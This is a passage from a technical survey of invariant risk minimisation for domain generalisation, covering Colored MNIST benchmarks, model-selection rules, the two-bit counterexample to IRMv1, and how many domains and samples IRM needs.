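IRM's 2019 model did much worse on the source domains than ERM's, so a researcher who picked models by source accuracy would have rejected it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing a model. For each method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random settings, chose one by each rule, and repeated the procedure three times. They held out each of the three colour domains in turn, whereas the 2019 experiment held out only the reversed one. These are the accuracies from the final version of their paper (ICLR 2021). The column headings show how often colour agrees with the label in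 the held-out domain.

| Selection rule | Method | 90% | 80% | 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on source-domain data | ERM | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| | IRM | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 |
| Accuracy on a left-out source domain | ERM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| | IRM | 46.7 | 51.2 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
| Accuracy on test-domain data (oracle) | ERM | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
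| | IRM | 72.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 |

(The paper's description of the data set gives slightly different colour rates, but its result tables use the 2019 ones. Its first version, from 2020, had averages of 52.0 for ERM and 51.8 for IRM with source-domain selection, and 58.5 and 70.2 with oracle selection.)

With source-domain selection, IRM's advantage on the reversed domain shrinks from 49.8 points to 0.2. The validation images come from the same two domains as the training images, so a model that follows the colour scores about 85% on them, while one that ignores it scores at most 75%. DomainBed draws $\lambda$ from a range of 0.1 to 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about half of the draws are above 100. But when such a setting suppresses the colour, source-domain selection favours one that doesn't. All fourteen methods in the study, including IRM, scored between 9.8% and 10.5%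 on the reversed domain, roughly what a model scores using colour alone.

The other two held-out domains hardly test the difference between ERM and IRM. When the 80% domain is held out, the sources are the 90% and 10% domains, and the colour agrees with the label half the time on average, so ERM has no shortcut to learn. When the 90% domain is held out, the average agreement is 45%, and this correlation is too weak to outweigh the digit's shape. In both cases ERM learns the digit and gets close to the 75% ceiling without an invariance penalty.

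That ceiling applies only to predictors that ignore the colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tested adaptive risk minimisation, which gives the network a summary of the domain along with each image. With source-domain selection, it reached 82.0% when the 90% domain was held out, well above ERM and IRM.

Leaving out a source domain for validation did worse here, although it sounds better suited to domain shift. With only two source domains, it means training on just one, so IRM has no second domain to compare. If the 90% domain is the test domain, the two validation runs train on 80% agreement and validate on 10%, then the reverse. Models that follow colour get about 10% and 20% on these runs, while a model that has learned nothing gets 50%. The rule probably picked settings under which the network barely learns, which would explain the scores near 50%. If the reversed domain is the test domain,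 models that follow colour again score well on both validation domains. IRM's 23.1% there has a standard error of 10.7, so it is weak evidence of an advantage over ERM's 10.0%.

IRM regains a large lead over ERM only under oracle selection, scoring 58.5% to ERM's 28.7% on the reversed domain. On the other two domains the methods are within half a point of each other, with ERM slightly ahead when the 80% domain is held out, so nearly all of IRM's 9.9-point lead in the oracle average comes from the reversed domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that oracle selection is not a valid way to benchmark methods, since it uses labelled data from the domain that is supposed to be unseen. The oracle result does show that some IRM settings avoid most of the shortcut, but finding them without knowing that the colour will reverse remains an unsolved problem.

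### A wider difference between the source domains

*An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) reports that IRMv1 does better on variants of Colored MNIST in which the colour's agreement with the label differs more between the source domains. The calculation above suggests why. If the agreement rates are 75% and 95% instead of 80% and 90%, their average is still 85%, so ERM learns the same predictor with the same average loss. But that predictor's gradients in the two domains double, so the squared gradients quadruple. The penalty weight needed for the shape-only predictor to beat ERM's on the IRMv1 objective therefore drops from about 62 to about 16.

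A wider difference also makes the gradients easier to distinguish from sampling noise. IRM's advantage on this test therefore depends on how clearly the shortcut varies across the training domains and how badly it fails in the new one.

### More label noise

Qiao and Low varied the share of flipped labels from zero to 25%. They used DomainBed's code and chose the settings with a small validation set from the test distribution. The accuracies below are for the reversed domain. The heading "averages" in their table refers to averages over three trials, since the experiment did not test the other two domains. The last two columns give the share of mislabelled training images for which the model reproduced the wrong label.

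| Label noise | ERM accuracy | IRM accuracy | Wrong labels reproduced, ERM | Wrong labels reproduced, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 96.8% | – | – |
| 5% | 89.2% | 89.5% | 26.6% | 16.6% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 86.5% | 31.7% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 63.1% | 76.6% | 53.7% | 32.0% |
| 25% | 39.5% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 26.8% |

Without noise, the digit determines the label, and ERM is as good as IRM even though the colour still reverses. IRM's advantage appears at 10% noise and reaches 33.7 points at 25%.

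The size of that last gap is uncertain. IRM's 73.2% has a standard error of 9.1 over three trials, so at least one trial must have scored above 82% and at least one below 65%. A score above 82% also means the 75% ceiling cannot apply here, presumably because Qiao and Low added the noise to the source domains and tested on clean labels. Their 73.2% is therefore not comparable with the 66.9% from 2019, even though the nominal noise rate is the same.

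Qiao and Low explain the trend by memorisation. A large network can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, by learning a general rule and memorising the exceptions. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong and the shortcut agrees with the true label at rate $\gamma$. A network that uses the digit has to memorise a share $\eta$ of the examples, and one that uses the shortcut has to memorise $1-\gamma+(2\gamma-1)\eta$. With $\gamma=0.85$ and no noise, these are 0% and 15%. With 25% noise, they are 25% and 32.5%. Noise therefore reduces the extra share that the shortcut network has to memorise from 15% to 7.5%, which matters if the shortcut is also easier to learn. Qiao and Low prove a version of this for linear classifiers with more parameters than examples. In the 2019 construction, the effect of noise would be stronger because the colour follows the flipped label. At 25%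 noise, a network that uses the digit has to memorise 25% of the examples, and one that uses the colour only 15%.

They also trace how IRMv1 resists memorisation. To fit a wrong label, the network has to become confident in it. But once the network is confident enough about any example, the penalty reverses the direction of the update and lowers that confidence. With $\lambda$ above about 100, the loss on a single example oscillates instead of approaching zero.

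If this is right, part of IRM's win on Colored MNIST may come from ordinary resistance to overfitting, which has little to do with comparing domains. The measurements don't show how large that part is, because a model can reproduce a wrong label without memorising anything if the colour follows that label. A high share of reproduced errors could therefore also mean that the model uses colour. And when Qiao and Low added label noise to real photographs, IRM had no consistent advantage over ERM.

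### Searching for the worst colour scheme

A 10% agreement rate is only one of many ways the colour could behave in a new domain. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) searches for the new domain in which a given classifier makes the most errors. The method starts from a causal diagram that states which parts of the data-generating process may change, in this case only how images get their colour. It then trains generative networks to reproduce the two source domains, and varies the colouring while keeping the other parts of the process fixed.

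The estimated worst-case error was about 95% for ERM and 90% for group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of the worst source domain. For IRM it was 65%, much better than ERM but worse than the 50% error of random guessing. For a greyscale model it was 25%. IRM's 65% error corresponds to 35% accuracy, far below the 66.9% from 2019 and the 58.5% from DomainBed with oracle selection.

The harsher domain is probably not the main reason for that difference. If the colour depends only on the label, a model's accuracy changes linearly with the agreement rate. A line through the 2019 scores for IRM, 70.8% at an average agreement of 85% and 66.9% at 10%, gives about 66% when the colour is always wrong. The same calculation for ERM gives about 8%, close to the 5% that Jalaldoust and colleagues estimated. Their IRM model must therefore have relied on the colour far more than the 2019 model did.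 The two IRM results are better evidence of how much IRM varies between training runs or choices of settings than of the effect of extreme domains.

Jalaldoust and colleagues also used the search to train a classifier. They repeatedly generated the worst domain for the current model, added data from it to the training set, and retrained to minimise the highest error over the generated domains. The first generated domain had nearly all label-1 images in one colour, and the second reversed the colours. Colour therefore didn't help predict the label across both domains, and the worst-case error of a model trained on them fell to about 25%, the lowest possible. In DomainBed, ERM came almost as close to this limit when its source domains had opposite colour schemes. Their method instead generated the opposing domain using a causal diagram, which specified that the colour might change. Neither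 ERM nor IRM is given that information, so Jalaldoust and colleagues caution against a direct comparison.

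## A two-bit problem where the practical IRM penalty picks the wrong predictor

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that a predictor could have an IRMv1 penalty of zero without being invariant. They left open whether such a predictor could also have a low enough loss to beat the invariant predictor on the full objective. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can, using a problem small enough to solve by hand.

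The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first input bit, $X_1$, agrees with the label at the same rate in every domain, while the second, $X_2$, agrees at a rate that varies. Given the label, the two bits err independently. This is Colored MNIST without the images, with $X_1$ in place of the digit and $X_2$ in place of the colour. Write

$$a=\mathbb{E}[X_1Y],\qquad b_e=\mathbb{E}_e[X_2Y].$$

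A bit that agrees with the label 90% of the time has a correlation of $0.9-0.1=0.8$ with it. At 50% agreement the correlation is zero, and below that it is negative.

### What IRM and its linear version require

Two bits give only four possible inputs, so a representation amounts to a choice of which inputs to group together. Full IRM requires each group to have the same mean label in every domain. Kamath and colleagues checked every possible grouping and found that only three meet this requirement. Two of these, putting all the inputs together and grouping them by whether the bits match, lead to a predictor that always outputs zero. The third groups inputs by $X_1$ and gives the invariant predictor, $aX_1$.

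IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the outputs would lower the loss. With squared error and an infinitely large penalty weight, its requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(f(X)-Y)\,f(X)\big]=0\quad\text{for every source domain } e.$$

For a predictor $f=w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, this becomes

$$w_1^2+w_2^2-aw_1+b_e\,w_2(2aw_1-1)=0.$$

The left-hand side is a straight line in $b_e$. If it is zero in two domains with different $b_e$, then $w_2(2aw_1-1)=0$ and $w_1^2+w_2^2=aw_1$. Setting $w_2=0$ gives the invariant predictor and the zero predictor. But the first equation also holds when

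$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

These two extra solutions use both bits. In the earlier regression, the same argument showed that the coefficient on the reading had to be zero. Here the coefficient on $X_2$ can be nonzero because the variance of $X_2$ is the same in every domain. Kamath and colleagues first found the extra solutions numerically, and they credit the closed form to Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors.

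### Lower training loss, worse predictions

Suppose the first bit agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the second agrees 80% of the time in one source domain and 75% in the other. The extra solution with positive $w_2$ is $0.625X_1+0.331X_2$. ERM, with equal weight on the two domains, gives $0.692X_1+0.246X_2$, and the invariant predictor is $0.8X_1$. The table shows half the mean squared error, which is the loss Kamath and colleagues use.

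| How often the second bit agrees | ERM | Invariant predictor | Extra solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (source) | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.151 |
| 75% (source) | 0.161 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| 90% (new) | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.118 |
| 50% (new) | 0.216 | 0.180 | 0.250 |
| 10% (new) | 0.304 | 0.180 | 0.382 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM in the last row, but their own ERM predictor gives 0.30. The ranking is the same.)

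The extra solution has zero penalty and a lower source loss than the invariant predictor, so the linear version of IRM selects it. It relies on the second bit more than ERM does, so it does worse than ERM in any new domain where that bit agrees with the label less than about 80% of the time. Tuning $\lambda$ doesn't help, because as $\lambda$ grows, IRMv1's solution moves smoothly from ERM's coefficients to those of the extra solution and relies more on the second bit.

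The penalty misses the problem because errors on different inputs cancel. In the 80% domain, when both bits are $+1$, the mean label is 0.946 and the extra solution outputs 0.956, which is slightly too high. When the second bit is $-1$ instead, the mean label is 0.385 and the output is 0.294, which is too low. Weighted by output and frequency, the two errors contribute $+0.007$ and $-0.007$ to the gradient. In the 75% domain the contributions are larger, $+0.018$ and $-0.018$, but also cancel. A check that also tested the effect of adding a small multiple of the output's cube, for example, would detect the problem, because it would weight the two errors differently and they would no longer cancel.

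Choosing the wrong predictor here harms the predictions' confidence but doesn't change their accuracy. All three predictors have the same sign as $X_1$, so each is right 90% of the time in every domain, including the one where the second bit reverses. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would not distinguish them.

The failure was milder in trained networks. Kamath and colleagues ran ERM and IRMv1 on a Colored MNIST version of this example, with 100 random choices of settings. The two methods had about the same test loss, whereas the exact solution predicts a higher loss for IRMv1. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem.

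### Why more data and more domains do not help

The calculation uses the exact distributions, so more data would not change the result. Adding source domains of the same kind doesn't help either, because the extra solutions have zero gradient for every value of $b_e$.

For predictors of the form $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, the failure requires two conditions:

1. The extra solutions exist only if $a^2>\tfrac12$, which means that the first bit agrees with the label more than 85.4% or less than 14.6% of the time.
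2. One of them has a lower average source loss than the invariant predictor exactly when $|\bar b|>|a|\sqrt{2a^2-1}$, where $\bar b$ is the average of $b_e$ over the source domains.

With $a=0.8$, the second condition holds if the second bit's average agreement is above 71.2% or below 28.8%. New source domains can therefore fix the linear version only by moving that average between 28.8% and 71.2%. The 2019 version of Colored MNIST does not meet the first condition, because the digit agrees with the label only 75% of the time. Kamath and colleagues found the same kind of failure with logistic loss when the first bit agrees with the label more than 92.3% of the time.

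A flexible model can fail outside these limits. If the model also includes a constant and a multiple of $X_1X_2$, there are four coefficients but still only two equations, so a continuum of predictors has zero penalty. Suppose the first bit agrees 85% of the time, just below the cut-off, and the second agrees as often as before. The predictor $0.66X_1+0.11X_2+0.057X_1X_2+0.105$ then has almost exactly zero penalty in every domain, and its average source loss is 0.239, lower than the invariant predictor's 0.255.

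### Two invariant predictors and a changing loss

Full IRM avoids all of these solutions. But Kamath and colleagues give a second example in which full IRM itself selects a poor predictor, even though the right invariances can be identified from the source domains.

Both inputs now take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. In every domain, the mean label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. The label's dependence on both inputs together changes between domains, so no invariant predictor can use both. IRM selects whichever of $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ has the lower loss in the source domains.

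$X_1$ is zero with probability $\tfrac13$ in every domain. $X_2$ is zero with probability $\tfrac13+2\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ varies between $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$ across domains. An input of zero gives a prediction of zero, so the loss of $0.3X_2$ varies too. It equals $0.47+0.09\theta_e$, while the loss of $0.3X_1$ is always 0.47. If $\theta_e$ is negative in every source domain, $0.3X_2$ has the lower loss in all of them, and IRM picks it. In a new domain with $\theta_e$ near $\tfrac13$, $X_2$ is almost always zero, and the loss of $0.3X_2$ approaches 0.5, the loss of always predicting zero.

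No approximation is involved here, so the failure comes from the idea of invariance itself. A stable relationship between a feature and the label does not guarantee that the feature will stay useful. Requiring the features and the label to have the same joint distribution in every domain would rule out $0.3X_2$. But no informative predictor of this kind can meet that requirement if the label frequencies differ between domains, and Kamath and colleagues consider it too strict for some problems.

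Small estimation errors can also break exact invariance. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit domains in which the linear version finds the invariant predictor and shifted the bits' error rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. The linear version then returned the zero predictor. Full IRM has the same difficulty, because relationships estimated from finite samples almost never match exactly across domains.

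### Is the flaw in IRM itself?

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure of IRMv1 to what they call a "fundamental design flaw" in IRM. With squared error, IRM requires the mean label at each output to equal that output: $\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid f]=f$. The domains then match one another only indirectly, because each of them matches the same fixed value. Once the check covers only rescalings, the requirement shrinks to

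$$\mathbb{E}_e[fY]=\mathbb{E}_e[f^2],$$

and the right-hand side can vary by domain. For the extra solution above, both sides are 0.698 in the 80% domain and 0.665 in the 75% domain. The equation holds in each, but neither side is invariant.

This explains the mechanism well, but Huh and Baidya overstate the problem when they conclude that restricted IRM has no meaningful form of invariance. In the earlier regression, the restricted constraint left only the invariant predictor and the zero predictor. Full IRM also solves the two-bit problem, but the restricted version does not guarantee invariance in general.

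Their alternative, MRI, compares the mean output for each label across domains. Its practical version requires $\mathbb{E}_e[fY]$ to be the same in every domain. In the two-bit problem, $aw_1+b_ew_2$ must then be constant, which forces $w_2=0$ and removes the extra solutions. However, MRI assumes that the label and the invariant features each have the same distribution in every domain. This assumption fails in the regression, where $\mathbb{E}[X_1Y]=s$ was 4 in one source domain and 0.25 in the other, so MRI would rule out the invariant predictor and leave only the zero predictor.

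Huh and Baidya tested both methods on a Colored MNIST variant in which the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time. The colour agrees 100% and 80% of the time in the source domains and 10% in the test domain. These are the test results:

| Method | Cross-entropy loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1, ordinary penalty | 0.69 | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.47 | 91% |
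| MRI, augmented Lagrangian | 0.29 | 90% |
| ERM trained without the colour correlation | 0.24 | 94% |

The augmented Lagrangian method keeps a running correction for constraint violations, so it can enforce the constraint with a moderate penalty weight. With the ordinary penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to the zero predictor, whose loss is 0.69. With the augmented Lagrangian, IRMv1 matched MRI's accuracy, but its loss remained much higher, as one would expect if it still used colour. On the photograph datasets VLCS and Terra Incognita, neither method improved significantly on ERM.

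### The scale of the target

Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, compared IRMv1 with ERM on regressions with both causes and effects of the target as inputs. They drew the true weights linking these variables from a Gaussian with a scale of 0.35 or 0.1. IRMv1 outperformed ERM in all four settings at the larger scale and did worse in all four at the smaller one.

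They suggest that IRMv1 does worse when the true weights are far from the dummy classifier's value of 1. This probably isn't the full explanation, because the representation can absorb weights of any size while the dummy stays at 1. Another possible explanation is the target's units. Multiplying the target and the predictions by $c$ multiplies the squared error by $c^2$ but the squared gradient by $c^4$. Training on the rescaled target with penalty weight $\lambda$ is therefore the same as training on the original target with penalty weight $c^2\lambda$. For example, recording a length in metres instead of centimetres weakens the penalty by a factor of 10,000.

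If everything in Xiao and Madhyastha's regressions had shrunk in proportion, the penalty would have become about 12 times weaker. The noise did not shrink, so this can be only part of the explanation. Smaller weights also make the target's effects less informative about the target, so ERM gains less by relying on them. Rescaling only the inputs would not change the best linear predictor under either objective, because the coefficients can compensate, but it could affect how easily training finds that predictor.

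The original IRM constraint doesn't depend on the target's units, so this weakness comes from the penalty. Scale causes a different problem in classification. When a linear model separates the source data perfectly, scaling up its outputs can drive both the loss and the gradient towards zero, whichever features it uses. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves that the IRMv1 penalty then favours large margins, which don't show that a predictor is invariant.

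### Repairs that compare losses

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) keeps the IRMv1 penalty but extrapolates it beyond the source domains. This cannot fix the two-bit example, because the extra solution has zero penalty in every domain of the family.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead add the V-REx penalty (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) on differences between the domains' losses. The extra solution has losses of 0.151 and 0.167 in the source domains, while the invariant predictor has a loss of 0.180 in both. Chen and colleagues prove that in every two-bit problem of this kind, the predictors that make both penalties zero are exactly full IRM's solutions. Comparing losses would also help in the example with two invariant predictors, because only $0.3X_1$ has the same loss in every domain.

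This repair assumes that the invariant predictor is equally accurate in every domain. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) points out that V-REx requires the variance of the label given the features to be constant across domains, whereas IRM needs only a constant mean. In the regression, that variance changed, and the only linear predictor with equal risk in all domains was the reading $X_2$ by itself. A large V-REx penalty alone would therefore select the shortcut, and no linear predictor would satisfy both penalties exactly.

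On the Colored MNIST version of the failure case, Chen and colleagues report test accuracies of 73.3% for ERM, 76.8% for IRMv1, 82.9% for V-REx, and 81.6% for IRMv1 and V-REx combined. Most of the improvement seems to come from equalising the losses, as V-REx does. An optimiser that adjusted the weights of the combined penalties during training raised their accuracy to 83.7%, compared with 86.5% for a model trained without the shortcut.

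## How many source domains and samples IRM needs

Full IRM solved the two-bit problem that IRMv1 failed on. But it too can fail when there are at least as many spurious features as source domains, and collecting more data from the same domains doesn't help. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski prove this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, using a model simple enough that they can calculate how many domains are needed.

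### The Gaussian model

The label $y$ is $+1$ with a fixed probability and $-1$ otherwise. Two groups of features depend on it:

$$z_c\sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_s\sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every domain. The $d_s$ spurious features $z_s$ have a mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the domain $e$. Both are latent, so the learner sees only an input $x=f(z_c,z_s)$ that mixes them without losing information, much as pixels mix an animal's shape with its background. The learner has unlimited data from each of $m$ source domains.

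If a single feature has mean $\pm\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the log-odds of the label are $2\mu/\sigma^2$ times the feature, plus a constant. The feature passes IRM's check only if $\mu/\sigma^2$ is the same in every source domain.

For a linear $f$ and a linear representation, the theorem has two parts:

1. If $m>d_s$, every informative representation that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features, except in coincidental cases such as one domain's mean being a weighted average of the others.
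2. If $m\le d_s$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower source loss than the best invariant predictor. IRM therefore prefers it.

### Two domains and three spurious features

With two source domains and three spurious features, a weighted sum of the features passes the check if its mean divided by $\sigma_e^2$ is the same in both domains. That gives two equations for three unknown weights, so there is always a solution.

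Suppose all variances are 1, the two labels are equally common, and the spurious means for $y=+1$ are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Source 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

Each of the three spurious features fails the check by itself, but their sum has mean $\pm3$ and variance 3 in both domains. If we add an invariant feature with mean $\pm1$ and variance 1, a predictor that uses both this feature and the sum is right 97.7% of the time in both source domains, compared with 84.1% for a predictor that uses the invariant feature alone. In a new domain where the three spurious means change sign, the combined predictor's accuracy falls to 15.9%, while the invariant predictor's stays at 84.1%.

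In this example, the two mean vectors also have the same length. Domain-balanced ERM with logistic loss therefore finds the same linear predictor as IRM, so IRM's constraint has no benefit here.

A third source domain with means $(1,0,0)$ would rule out the sum, because the sum has mean $\pm1$ there. But three times the first feature, minus the second, plus the third has mean $\pm3$ in all three domains, so it still passes. Adding a fourth domain, for example with means $(0,1,0)$, leaves no spurious combination that passes. In the two-bit problem, by contrast, more domains of the same kind didn't help IRMv1.

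Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six spurious features. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy using only the invariant features, and 99.8% using all nine if there was no shift. With up to six source domains, IRM performed much like ERM and failed when they reversed the spurious means. It came close to the invariant predictor with more than six domains, and occasionally with exactly six. Training was unstable and often collapsed to ERM's solution unless they tuned the penalty weight and learning rate carefully.

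The original theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues also requires the number of domains to grow with the size of the problem. They call this requirement pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments. Colored MNIST, which has two source domains and one planted shortcut, fits the newer count, but natural photographs could easily contain hundreds of independent shortcuts.

Labels with more than two classes can reduce the number of domains needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) replaces IRM's objective with a direct search for the directions in which the class averages move between domains. Each additional domain provides one such direction per class, so with $k$ classes and $d_s$ spurious features the method needs $d_s/k$ domains, rounded up, plus one. For six spurious features and three classes, that is three domains instead of seven.

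### A nonlinear predictor can hide its shortcut

Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that counting domains is not enough for nonlinear models. They construct a predictor that follows one rule near the source data and another elsewhere:

1. Draw a ball around each source domain's spurious mean and another around its mirror image, which is the mean for the opposite label.
2. For an input whose spurious features fall inside any ball, use only the invariant features.
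3. For any other input, use all the features, as ERM would.

The construction relies on nearly all high-dimensional noise lying at about the same distance from its mean. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, that distance is about 10, so a ball of radius 14.1 around the mean misses fewer than four examples in a million. On the source domains, this predictor therefore behaves almost identically to the invariant one. Its penalty is tiny because the penalty shrinks with the square of the share of examples outside the balls, and its loss on those examples is lower than the invariant predictor's.

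If a new domain's mean is 20 units from the centre of every ball, its examples typically lie about $\sqrt{20^2+10^2}\approx22$ units from those centres, so they fall outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious features also reverse strongly enough, the theorem gives an error rate of at least nearly 97.5%.

The theorem shows that the penalised objective cannot reliably exclude such a predictor, but it doesn't show that training a neural network would produce one. Training may instead lead to smoother functions that don't switch rules at the edge of a ball. Even so, a near-zero penalty on the source domains is weak evidence about how a flexible model behaves far from them.

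### When more samples help

Ahuja and colleagues asked how many examples each method needs to get close to the right predictor. They analysed a version of IRM that minimises the average loss among candidate predictors whose estimated IRMv1 penalty is below a tolerance $\epsilon$. Under covariate shift, the following total numbers of examples are enough:

$$n_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},\qquad
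n_{\mathrm{IRM}}=\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal H|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}.$$

Here $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidate predictors, $L$ is a bound on the loss, and $L'$ is a bound on its gradient with respect to the dummy classifier. The result guarantees that the average loss will be within $\nu$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. It assumes that the right predictor is one of the candidates and that every domain covers the whole input space.

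The second term in IRM's bound comes from estimating the penalty. It doesn't grow with the number of candidates, so the first term dominates when there are enough of them. With a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the first term is only 4% larger than ERM's bound. The two methods have the same target and need about the same amount of data, so IRM has no advantage here.

The comparison changes if a spurious feature is anti-causal, meaning that the label influences it, or confounded, meaning that it shares a hidden cause with the label. ERM's bound stays the same, but it now guarantees closeness to a predictor that uses the shortcut. No amount of data removes this bias. For IRM, a sufficient number of examples is

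$$n_{\mathrm{IRM}}=\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},$$

and the squared distance between its coefficients and the right ones is then at most $\epsilon$. Halving the guaranteed distance means dividing $\epsilon$ by four, which takes 16 times as many examples. (Ahuja and colleagues later corrected an error in the proof, but the bound did not change.)

This positive result does not contradict the impossibility result for the Gaussian model, because it assumes enough different source domains. For a linear model, this assumption requires at least as many domains as input dimensions. For a polynomial of degree $p$ in $d$ inputs, the required number grows like $d^p$. The result also excludes candidates close to the zero predictor, whose penalty would otherwise be small enough to pass. It covers only linear and polynomial models, so it does not apply to the predictor with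 the balls, which switches rules abruptly.

### Colored MNIST with more and less data

Ahuja and colleagues tested the theory with several versions of Colored MNIST. In all of them, the way colour relates to the label reverses in the held-out domain:

- The anti-causal version is the original one.
- In the confounded version, colour depends on whether a label was flipped. Colour alone doesn't predict the label, but together with the digit it does.
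- In the covariate-shift version, there are no flipped labels. The shortcut comes from keeping some combinations of colour and digit more often than others.

The table gives accuracy on the held-out domain, averaged over ten trials.

| Training images | Covariate shift: ERM | IRM | Anti-causal: ERM | IRM | Confounded: ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 22.0% | 22.9% | 34.8% | 34.4% |
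| 5,000 | 76.1% | 71.2% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| 10,000 | 84.2% | 85.2% | 25.3% | 39.6% | 33.1% | 40.7% |
| 30,000 | 90.1% | 88.8% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 32.7% | 53.0% |
| 60,000 | 91.9% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 67.2% | 32.4% | 55.1% |

Under covariate shift, both methods improve with more data, and neither is consistently better. In the other two versions, ERM barely improves, and IRM outperforms it only with at least 10,000 images. Even with 60,000 images, IRM's accuracy in the confounded version is 55.1%, only slightly better than guessing.

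The choice of settings favoured IRM. Ahuja and colleagues selected the penalty weight by accuracy on source-domain data, a rule that removed IRM's advantage in DomainBed. But they tried only four values, all between 10,000 and 100,000, so they could not have selected a weak penalty.

In their regressions with ten inputs and two source domains, IRM's advantage didn't always require a lot of data. With 50 examples of the confounded regression, the squared distance from the correct coefficients was 1.48 for ERM and 0.59 for IRM, but with 2,000 examples it was 0.07 for both. ERM's bias was small in this regression, so most of its error with 50 examples came from limited data.

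### The domains have to overlap

IRM compares the labels of examples that have the same features but come from different domains, so it needs domains whose features overlap. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of birds in one domain and sketches in another. If even the ideal representation puts photographs and sketches in separate regions, a flexible classifier can use a different rule in each region and be optimal in both domains, whether or not the two rules agree.

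They suggest this as one reason why IRM didn't beat ERM on DomainBed's image collections. Their other reason is that people labelled those images by looking at them, so the shift may be mostly covariate shift. They also propose a rough diagnostic: if the representations overlap well and ERM models trained separately on each domain disagree a lot, the models are probably using shortcuts and IRM may help. These suggestions come from a fictional dialogue at the end of the paper, and no theorem or experiment in the paper tests them.

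Partial overlap can also cause trouble. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) studies covariate shift in the invariant features themselves. For example, two hospitals may have different shares of smokers even though smoking raises the risk of lung cancer equally in both. IRM's constraint allows this, but IRMv1 averages its gradient over all of a domain's examples. If a model breaks invariance only for a rare kind of patient, the violation has little effect on the average.

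If the violation affects 5% of a domain's examples, the average gradient is 1/20 as large as when it affects all of them, and the squared penalty is 1/400 as large. The sampling noise in the penalty, which is proportional to $1/n$, does not shrink, so detecting the violation takes roughly 400 times as many examples.

Wong and colleagues support their claim with simulations but do not give a bound. In one simulation with a large shift, IRM still relied on the spurious feature at the largest sample sizes they tried, around 10,000. They also made a version of Colored MNIST in which some digits have noisier labels than others. IRM's accuracy was 67.2% when every domain had the same mix of digits and 61.3% when the mixes differed. With standard errors of 2.7 and 4.7 points, the drop could easily be due to chance.

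Their own method compares the domains' losses after reweighting the examples so that each domain effectively has the same mix of invariant features. It scored 75.1% and 74.7% on the same two tests. They chose models using data from the test distribution, as in oracle selection. The method's theorem for linear regression still requires more source domains than spurious dimensions. The method also needs the domains to overlap, because where they don't, the weights are zero and only the ERM loss remains.

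### When ERM is already close to invariant

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that a large shift among the source domains can also help ERM by bringing it close to the invariant predictor. They start from a regression like the one with the instrument reading, but fix the variance of the target's noise at 1 and change the variance of the instrument's error between domains. ERM's coefficient on the reading is then $1/(1+\bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is the average variance of the instrument's error. The coefficient is 0.33 with three domains whose variances are 1, 2 and 3, and 0.06 with thirty domains whose variances run from 1 to 30.

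ERM improves here because the reading has become a poor predictor on average, so ERM almost stops using it. The shift itself is not the cause, since a single source domain with an error variance of 15.5 would give the same coefficient of 0.06. In the earlier regression, by contrast, a source domain with a more variable target made ERM rely on the reading more.

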